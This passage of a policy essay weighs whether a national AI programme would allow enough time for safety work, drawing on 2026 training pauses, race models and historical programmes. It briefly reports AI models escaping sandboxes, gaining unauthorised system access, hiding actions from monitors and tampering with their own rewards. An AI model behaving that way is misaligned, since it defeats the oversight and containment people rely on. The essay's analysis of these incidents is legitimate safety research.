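| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement-learning environments | April | About a month |
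| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | After the July break-in | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | More than two weeks |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Summer | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

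Anthropic's April freeze was preventive. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it restored them only after repairs. The freeze did not prevent problems elsewhere, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests.

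After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters, then decided workload by workload what could resume. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). METR had published its investigation only two days earlier, which left outside scientists little time to use it before the run restarted.

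Some of these stops were probably too short. Just over three weeks after that restart, another OpenAI research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and the company stopped again. It then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every hole affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

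Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the longest delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said that no incident had prompted it and that it would last beyond January if safety work fell short, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, objected that no outsider had seen the original schedule or could check the new one. The critic still believed that something in the schedule had changed, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

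None of the pauses with a known length would by itself disrupt a national mission's timetable. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days total less than a month, while a mission might save ten months. But the companies spent much of that time on containment and monitoring. They know much less about how to train a model that doesn't look for ways to escape, and that work could take far longer than a few weeks.

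### Whether AI can do the safety work

If AI systems can do alignment research, a mission with ten times the chips could run many more of them and finish some of the work sooner. The example of the two 12-month tasks would then be less alarming, since the extra computing power could supply the sixfold labour. An AI that reads and writes much faster than a person could also shorten the sequential part by finishing each step sooner.

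Security work already shows some of this gain. The agents that attacked OpenAI's defences helped to find and close several holes within 11 days, and Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems during its pretraining delay. OpenAI's monitoring is largely automatic. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. The company estimates that this uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models, an amount that a government with many chips could easily supply.

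Experiments on misbehaviour can be quick too. To test whether cheating in training makes models dangerous, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The company published the result a month after it disclosed its July incidents. The experiment gave researchers one probable cause to work on, although Anthropic did not think cheating explained every failure.

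These tasks suit machines because their results are fairly easy to check, such as whether an agent got out of a sandbox. It is much harder to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well elsewhere. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as the summer incidents did, and it called the field "unsettled science". A thousand automated researchers relying on the same checks could all miss the same problems and report reassuring results.

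Human judgement was already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Its automated system flagged suspect training environments, but a person had to decide each case, and by the spring of 2026 flaws were turning up faster than staff could handle them. Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so bad environments stayed in use. More machines would have added to the queue. Anthropic could let AI decide instead, but it would then be trusting a model whose alignment it can't verify to judge another model's training.

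A good result for one model may not carry over to the next. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while the newer Astra never did. Four weeks later, the company halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

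Even accounting for automation, Lifland did not think researchers were a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and he called the companies' plans for automated safety research "nebulous". Amodei is more hopeful that developers can build AI safely, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he also wanted capabilities to advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Automation makes a shorter schedule less likely to be fatal, but it is weakest at judging whether safety work has succeeded, which is the judgement a rushed mission would need most.

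### Whether a programme with a deadline would stop

No government ordered the companies' pauses. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, it "voluntarily informed the administration", according to a White House official quoted in Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Companies can also reverse their commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it withdrew its promise to pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to control them. The director of a merged national project could stop every American frontier run with one order and would have no shareholders to satisfy. But the director might have promised the president a date, and each week of delay could look like a gain for China.

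Three historical programmes suggest how people behave under that pressure. In July 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told a small group at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the reaction produced energy faster than the hot air lost it, it would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist there, soon found that this almost certainly would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first bomb test. Even with generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react, they found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered.

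The episode shows that a secret programme in a hurry can take a catastrophic possibility seriously. We can learn little from it about whether the programme would have stopped if the answer had been worrying, because the answer was reassuring. The calculation also needed only a few people and well-understood physics, whereas alignment researchers have no equation that puts a limit on how a trained model will behave. Even good physicists could be wrong. In 1954 designers at Los Alamos assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it reacted, and the Castle Bravo test was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

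The 1957 fire at Windscale, in north-west England, happened in a weapons programme with a political deadline. The British government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban tests, and it hoped that success would restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. The Windscale reactors, built to make plutonium, also had to produce other bomb materials. Neutrons from the fuel caused energy to build up in the reactors' graphite, and operators had to release it periodically by carefully heating the graphite. Managers had lengthened the interval between these releases. In October, operators heated one reactor a second time during a release. Their instruments did not measure the temperature of its hottest parts, and the fuel caught fire.

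Sir William Penney, who led the official inquiry, blamed the second heating and the poor instruments. Lorna Arnold's history, *Windscale 1957* (1992), also described an organisation trying to meet military demands with too few experienced people. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding filters to the chimneys late in construction, despite the delay and considerable cost, and they caught much of the radioactive dust.

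The Windscale fire is a fair warning about using a system in new ways before its operators understand it, as OpenAI did when it restarted its tests after two days of repairs. But the comparison is limited because the fire was visible, the staff put it out with water and by shutting off the air, and the reactor did not copy itself or hide its behavior. Arnold's account also suggests that more skilled staff might have helped as much as more time, and a national mission could hire skilled staff.

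The Apollo programme had the most public deadline of the three. President John F. Kennedy had promised a landing on the Moon before 1970. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts in their spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA's review board found that the sealed cabin contained pressurised pure oxygen, a large amount of flammable material and vulnerable wiring, and that the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous. When NASA took delivery of the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering orders were still outstanding.

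The programme then stopped flying astronauts for more than 20 months. Engineers redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and changed the air in the cabin at launch, while uncrewed flights continued. NASA still met Kennedy's deadline, in July 1969. The Soviet Union stopped its crewed flights for 18 months after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967.

NASA's pause after the Apollo 1 fire shows that a national programme with a deadline can stop for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026. But three men had already died in public, and NASA could examine the burned spacecraft before anyone flew another. It had overlooked the same danger when the only evidence was a list of unfinished work. The alarm at OpenAI on 27 June was more like that list. A mission would probably have paused once the attack on Hugging Face became known, but it is much less clear that its staff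 would have stopped the run in June. Unlike the fire, a serious loss of control might leave nobody able to carry out the repairs.

### What the public would lose

Less time also gives outsiders fewer chances to find mistakes. METR estimates that a full investigation of a single incident could take months. If frontier models are replaced every few months, the report may describe a model that is no longer in use. A mission could admit reviewers earlier, but it would not yet have results to show them.

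Dissenters need time to reach someone who can act on their objections. Three weeks passed between the first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, and the bombing of Hiroshima. The day after the test, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that asked President Harry Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities involved before using the bomb. Truman almost certainly never saw it, partly because the Army was slow to pass it on. More time might not have changed his decision, but it would have given the scientists another chance to be heard.

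Legislatures are slower still. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree. Legislatures can move faster in a crisis. Congress passed a rescue package of more than $2 trillion in March 2020, two weeks after the president declared the pandemic a national emergency. But Congress had often decided how to hand out money before, and rules for a technology that nobody has yet used are harder to write quickly.

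Some of the necessary ideas may not exist yet. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) pointed out that the superpowers took decades to develop their procedures for managing the risk of nuclear war, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than humans. Many of those procedures followed dangerous experiences. For example, the hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. If so, a shorter schedule would leave governments little time to learn from it.

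A mission would need public money, so Congress would have to vote on it. Nobody votes on a company's training run, and an advocate can fairly say that a debate about the mission would be more democratic than what happens now. But legislators would first vote when they know least about the models, and later votes may come too late or without the facts. In 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, sent the spacecraft's builder a severe review of its delays and poor workmanship. Congress kept funding the programme and learned of the review only after the Apollo 1 fire.

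## How competition changes the safety that developers choose

A developer that spends a month testing a model gives its rivals a month to catch up. Competing developers may therefore all test less than they would alone, even if each fears an accident. A national mission could ease this pressure by merging American developers or by putting the country further ahead of China. It could also add to the pressure by leading both countries to believe that coming second would be intolerable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that helps to show which effect would be larger.

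### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended. The losers build nothing, so only the winner's safety affects the outcome.

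Safety and capability are measured on the same scale. A team can add one point to its score by dropping every precaution, which is five times what a rival gains from a capability advantage of 0.2.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the loss a team suffers when a rival succeeds in its place. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team with *e* = 0.5 is indifferent between certain success for its rival and a coin toss between its own success and disaster.

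Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with safety below *s* − *D*. By going just below that level, it gets an expected value of almost *s* − *D*. If it concedes, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

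*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *D*/*e*

The leader can be as safe as *D*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If *D* is larger than *e*, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Its safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for any number of teams, with *D* as the gap between the top two.

With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower chooses 0.2, which brings its score level with the leader's, but the leader wins ties in the model. Both teams would prefer a safer race, but neither can do better by changing its choice alone. If the leader became any more careful, it would lose to a follower that is half as careful.

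### What a mission would change

Suppose a mission raises the leader's advantage, *D*, from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity, *e*, stays at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. But if the mission also raises enmity to 1, the leader chooses only 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%. The risk depends on the ratio of *D* to *e*, so a mission makes the race safer only if it increases the leader's advantage by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. In this example the advantage grows by half, so the risk would return to 60% if enmity also grew by half, to 0.75.

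The follower's enmity matters here because the follower decides whether to cut safety to catch up. If the United States is ahead, the danger depends on how Chinese leaders would view an American victory. Advocates of a mission have usually argued that whoever comes second will be at the winner's mercy. That argument may persuade Congress to fund a larger lead, but it may also make Chinese officials more afraid of losing and more willing to cut safety.

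The effect of merging American companies depends on which rival limits the leader's safety most. Suppose a second American company is 0.2 behind the leader and a Chinese developer is 0.3 behind. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation also works for each follower separately, and the lowest resulting limit on the leader's safety applies. If enmity is 0.5 for every team, the second American company limits the leader's safety to 0.4, and the Chinese developer would limit it to 0.6. Merging the two American companies then lowers the risk from 60% to 40%. But if the Chinese developer's enmity is 1, it already limits the leader's safety to 0.3, so the merger alone doesn't change the risk.

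State support for competing companies would do less than merging them. If the government helped both American companies equally, both would move further ahead of the Chinese developer, but they would still be 0.2 apart and under the same pressure from each other.

A mission could also reduce the number of points developers give up for safety, for instance by paying for tests and sharing the results. Suppose full precautions require giving up *k* points instead of one. The leader's limit becomes *D*/(*k* × *e*). In the bad case above, where *D* is 0.3 and enmity is 1, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.75 would reduce the risk from 70% to 60%, and lowering it to 0.5 would reduce the risk to 40%. This may be a more dependable way to make the race safer than lengthening the lead, since a follower has less reason to feel threatened by cheaper safety tests than by a rival getting further ahead.

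### The number of rivals and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If *μ* is large, capability tends to decide the race, and cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning. If *μ* is near zero, the teams are almost equal, and the only stable outcome is for none to take any precautions. The table shows the risk from their formulas for *μ* = 2.

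| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safer with fewer teams in every row. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, and a team that relaxes its precautions has more rivals to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number. This gives advocates of a mission some support. If everyone's capability is known and a race between five developers becomes one between two national projects, the risk falls from 45% to 23%. If enmity also doubles, however, the risk falls only to 42%. These figures leave out any capability the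 merged teams gain by pooling their chips and staff, which would lower the risk if it widened the gap between the two projects.

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with more teams. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. This is a poor argument for keeping several developers, because the exception applies when skill matters so much that the race is already fairly safe.

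Knowing more about rivals' capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. When all capabilities are public, teams skimp on safety whenever the top two are close, even if both are strong. Knowing more lowers the risk when skill matters less and enmity is moderate. For example, with two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

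Armstrong and colleagues thought that building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects could reduce enmity, and that researchers could favour technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little. A national mission would be a joint project for the companies in it, but it would not join them with the foreign rival whose enmity is likely to be greatest.

### Luck

In real research the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and found that it changes the advice about secrecy. They consider two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, where each score is again capability minus safety. The first state wins with probability

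exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 5 and 98% when *m* is 20. In the limit as *m* grows to infinity, the state with the higher score always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck has less influence on who wins. When luck matters a great deal, a state has little reason to give up some safety, because doing so hardly improves its chances. In the most decisive races, even a tiny cut in safety can determine who wins.

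Decisiveness also determines whether openness improves safety. When information is public, a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners would be futile, so both sides can be careful. But two states that discover they are close have a strong reason to cut safety. In one worked example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer until *m* reached about 6, where a score 0.2 higher wins 77% of the time, and that secrecy was safer above that level.

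A mission would probably make American progress harder to see, so its effect on Chinese caution would depend partly on how decisive Chinese leaders thought the race was. They might think it decisive if they expected an intelligence explosion, which could turn a small head start into an enormous one. A crash programme would be evidence that American officials also saw the race as decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners just because it thinks its rival sees the race that way, though they leave modelling this possibility to future work.

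Emery-Xu and colleagues support their account with historical cases, which are suggestive at best. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might well have slowed that build-up, but that would have changed how many missiles the country built, and the model is about how carefully developers build. The early history of the atomic bomb is also weak evidence. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were much firmer and American spending was rising fast. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race becoming more decisive, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would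 have had much the same effect.

Two of their other results bear more directly on a mission. One concerns accidents caused by the side that loses. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety, but a losing developer can also cause a disaster with a model it is still testing. When both sides' safety counts, each side has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit. If neither side knows its own capability and enmity is at its maximum, giving the loser's safety the same weight as the winner's can halve the level of safety that both choose. A merger would reduce the number of American developers running risky tests, which helps whichever country is ahead.

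The other result is that when a government cares less about casualties, it cuts more corners, and its rival becomes less careful in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less, so a democracy would take more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy. An advocate of a mission could answer that this is a reason to get so far ahead that the autocracy gives up.

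### A rival that refuses to give up

A larger lead may not make a race safer. In the Armstrong model, the follower never wins, and a larger lead never makes the race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind can gamble. Two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait until it knows more, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. The state that is behind may catch up if the leader waits.

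The laggard waits if enmity is moderate, or if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners. The race then becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up, because it now has a system worth using. But a very hostile laggard that is only somewhat behind may use a dangerous system early, because it expects to lose a careful race. The leader may then act early too, to win before the laggard can cause an accident. In these conditions, the risk falls if the laggard catches up.

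This result is a problem for a mission, since a mission may leave China hostile and behind but still able to build something dangerous. Under the formula *D*/*e*, a larger lead would at least partly offset the greater hostility, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, the lead can itself drive China to gamble. A mission might avoid this by getting so far ahead that China had no realistic chance, but its lead would first have to pass through the range in which China might gamble.

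In the same model, safety research can backfire. Suppose two states each have a cautious system with a 5% risk of disaster and a powerful one with a 30% risk, and both use the cautious one. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15%. If that is low enough to tempt the states into using it, the risk from each deployment triples. Once states are using their most powerful systems anyway, further safety improvements do reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues also found that this point comes sooner when enmity is high. If a mission funds safety research, states will therefore probably offset some of the benefit by deploying more powerful systems, but this is hardly a reason not to fund the research.

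### Races played as games

People in role-playing games have behaved much as the more pessimistic models predict. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, with two teams playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

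Each turn represents two years. Teams choose up to two policy actions each, such as a treaty offer or a cyberattack, and divide their research effort between capabilities and safety. They can keep their choices secret. Research gives them successively more advanced technologies, leading towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe, with the odds depending on earlier safety work.

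Gruetzemacher and colleagues described how players behaved but did not count how often each behaviour occurred. They wrote that companies "almost always" raced when research was public, and that companies trying to deploy first tended to ignore safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement. No team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI delayed for safety, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Some players paused earlier, and those games often went better.

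The games also offer some support for a national mission. The companies usually behaved less responsibly than either government, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that nationalisation solved the coordination problem best, especially when an international agreement accompanied it. The form of state involvement also mattered. Players on the Chinese side could nationalise a company fairly easily, while the American side more often formed a partnership in which the company kept the final decision on deployment. Aschenbrenner predicted a similar merger, but he expected the state to have the final say.

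The games are weak evidence about how real governments would act. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and helped write the study. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people in Europe and North America, many of whom worked in AI or were training to, so the way they played the Chinese government mainly reflects what such people expect of China.

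The rules also encouraged racing. The designers gave each team its own conditions for victory and set up the game so that companies would get ahead unless governments acted early. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, when a player who waited had no further chance to win. Real developers expect to be in business next year, and they have sometimes waited, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The games are more useful for finding possibilities that planners have missed, such as an attack by the losing side, than for estimating how likely those possibilities are.

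### What the models leave out

Those pauses suggest that fear of disaster restrains leaders more than the Armstrong model allows. The model includes that fear only through *e*, which is a team's loss from a rival's victory divided by its loss from a disaster, both measured against winning. If a team values its own victory at 100, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −100, then *e* is 100/200, or 0.5. If it values a disaster at −900, *e* is 0.1. If the follower fears disaster that much and the leader's advantage is 0.2, the leader could take every precaution.

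The leader's own fear of disaster makes no difference in the two-team case, because the leader already chooses the greatest safety with which it can win. It can't stop the race, and the two teams choose at the same moment. If the leader could instead announce first that it would take every precaution, then with *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5 the follower would win with safety of almost 0.8, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to about 20%. The leader would be no worse off, and if it feared disaster more, it would prefer to lose in this way. A company might conceivably accept that, but the director of a mission that Congress had funded to come first seems much less likely to.

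Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states have good reason for such fear. If superintelligence could defeat any army, a state that lost control of its own would be in as much danger as its enemies. They also argue that superintelligence would give one state such an advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when loss of control is most likely. Two governments that believed this would have a low *e*, and each might hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. But a government that thinks its own engineers can control superintelligence will see little danger in racing. Everyone in the models knows the true risk of each choice, whereas an overconfident state would take more risk than it realised.

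The models also leave out liability. They allow only success or disaster, but a real developer can also have a costly accident that everyone survives. If it expects customers to leave and victims to sue, it has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. That incentive is weaker for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A national mission could weaken it further. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that people who blamed their cancers on fallout from bomb tests in Nevada could not recover damages from the government, because planning the tests was a matter of official discretion. Congress set up a compensation scheme three years later, but the testers had not had to account for it when they planned the tests.

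The basic model doesn't include regulators either, but they are easy to add. Suppose the law requires safety of at least 0.6. If it binds both teams in the first example, the follower can't go below 0.6, so the leader can choose 0.8 and still win, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. If it binds only the leader, the follower wins with safety just below 0.4 and the risk stays at about 60%. A single national project would make it easier to apply one standard to every American developer, but that standard could not bind a Chinese developer without an agreement. The government would also be regulating a race it was trying to win. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a race could weaken safety regulation as well as safety practice, and quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

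Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that all safety work slows a developer down. Some of it improves the product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model with over 100 times as many parameters but without that training. Carelessness can also slow a developer down, as OpenAI found when it had to stop training after the break-in at Hugging Face. If these benefits offset half the slowdown from safety work, the risk in the first example is 20% instead of 60%.

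Developers will do the profitable part of safety work whether or not they face competition. Competition threatens the part that customers can't see, such as months of testing for rare failures or searching for hidden bad behaviour in a model. A national mission would have no customers, so it would need some other reason to make its models reliable. It could fund the unprofitable work, but only if its director thought there was time.

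## Whether a national lead would buy time for safety

Advocates of a national mission argue that a lead would give its director time for safety work. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could stop for six months to check its systems and still be well ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Advocates can also use it to respond to the complaint that a mission would be hasty, since a country that hurries now might be able to go slowly later, when the systems are most dangerous.

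### The case for getting ahead

Aschenbrenner thought that with a two-month lead, the United States would fear China's intelligence explosion and rush through its own without finding out whether it could trust its systems. With a two-year lead, it might use some of that time to delay for six months during the explosion, or move a large share of its computing power from capabilities to alignment research. Moving computing power would also use up part of the lead. If progress were proportional to computing power, a developer that gave half its chips to alignment would need a year to make the progress it could otherwise make in six months.

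Aschenbrenner expected an American lead to end in an agreement with China. Once China saw that it couldn't win, the United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He thought an earlier treaty would probably fail, because if a few months' advantage could be decisive, each side would be too tempted to cheat.

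No single company can use its country's full lead for safety work. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of a domestic competitor and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it pauses for three months just before reaching AGI, the competitor gets there after one, so the country has delayed AGI by only one month. A merged project could pause for the full three months and still be five months ahead of China. Aschenbrenner made the same point in *The Project*, writing that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead".

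In a tentative 2024 analysis, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organisation Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing between companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies at once. A merger would also remove competitors' incentives to expose faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. In the example, a law that made every American developer wait three months would work as well as a merger. But no such law exists, and Congress would have to pass one in time.

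The state could also protect the lead from theft. Aschenbrenner expected it to vet staff strictly, move the researchers to a secure site and guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claimed that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory, though it added that a national project would not be easy to secure either.

A national lead could also affect who holds power. Past dictators have needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order or join a revolt. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines and have AI watch every citizen, so his rule might never end. Aschenbrenner preferred that democracies build superintelligence first because they can correct their mistakes. This is a serious reason to care who wins, but a democracy's lead would help only if it keeps control of its AI and remains a democracy.

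### What speed adds to the time available

A leading country can pause safely only until its rival catches up. It therefore has at most the time until the rival reaches AGI for safety work, which equals the time before its own AGI plus its lead.

Suppose, as an invented example, that American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 28. A mission brings American AGI forward by ten months, and China responds with its own programme, which brings Chinese AGI forward by six months. The table compares this case with a mission that China ignores, and with a policy that delays China by six months without affecting American development.

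| Case | American AGI (month) | Chinese AGI (month) | US lead (months) | Time before China arrives (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies continue | 24 | 28 | 4 | 28 |
| Mission, no Chinese response | 14 | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| Mission, Chinese response | 14 | 22 | 8 | 22 |
| No mission, China delayed | 24 | 34 | 10 | 34 |

If China responds to the mission, the American lead doubles, but the total time before China reaches AGI falls from 28 months to 22. If China ignores the mission, the total stays at 28 months, because the mission only moves ten months from before American AGI to after it. Delaying China gives a longer lead than a mission that provokes a response, and 12 more months in total.

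Export controls on chips and better security at American companies could delay China without bringing American AGI forward. But Rendall and colleagues noted that the American government had recently loosened its chip controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology were holding up, but most of the political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, and the democracies had not formed a coalition.

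An advocate can reply that a government committed to a mission would guard its chips and secrets more carefully, and that may be right. A lead could also add time indirectly, if it persuaded China to accept the agreement Aschenbrenner hoped for and stop short of building AGI. In both cases, the extra time comes from slowing China.

### When a month near AGI is worth more

A better reply is Forethought's view that time is particularly valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival. Researchers could then study the dangerous system itself and use copies of it as assistants.

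Suppose a month of safety work after AGI is worth *w* earlier months, and that the leader waits for the whole of its lead. In the example, the companies would get the equivalent of 24 + 4*w* months, and the mission, after China's response, would get 14 + 8*w*. The mission does better if *w* is above 2.5. More generally, if a mission speeds up the United States by *x* months and China by *y*, it comes out ahead when

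*w* > *x* / (*x* − *y*)

If China doesn't speed up in response, the mission helps as long as a month of safety work after AGI is worth more than a month before it. If China reaches AGI eight months sooner, a month of work after AGI must be worth more than five months before it. If China reaches AGI ten months sooner, the mission gains no lead and can't make up for the lost time for safety work before AGI.

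A multiple of 2.5 seems plausible for some alignment research, since a team might well learn more from a month with AGI than from ten weeks with a weaker model. That would require either that weaker models lack the worst faults or that people could trust AGI as a research assistant. Its operators would also have to contain it while they studied it, which OpenAI failed to do with much weaker agents in July 2026. Treaty talks and six-month tests gain much less from waiting for AGI, because they take about as long whenever they begin. The mission mostly just leaves six months less time to complete them.

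The calculation is also biased towards the mission because it counts every month before AGI as an ordinary month, although models in the last few months would be nearly as useful to study as AGI itself. Suppose each of the companies' last six months before AGI is also worth *w*, and the mission gets through the same stage in three months. The companies then get 18 + 10*w* and the mission gets 11 + 11*w*, so the mission comes out ahead only if *w* is above 7.

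Competing companies, however, might not wait at all. They would then get only the 24 months before AGI, and a mission that waited out its full eight-month lead would do better if *w* were above 1.25. This is the calculation's best argument for a mission, but it depends far more on the merger than on speed. A merged project that kept to the companies' timetable and gave its extra chips to safety research would have all 24 months before AGI and could then wait the original four. It would also give China less reason to hurry.

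### How long the lead is now

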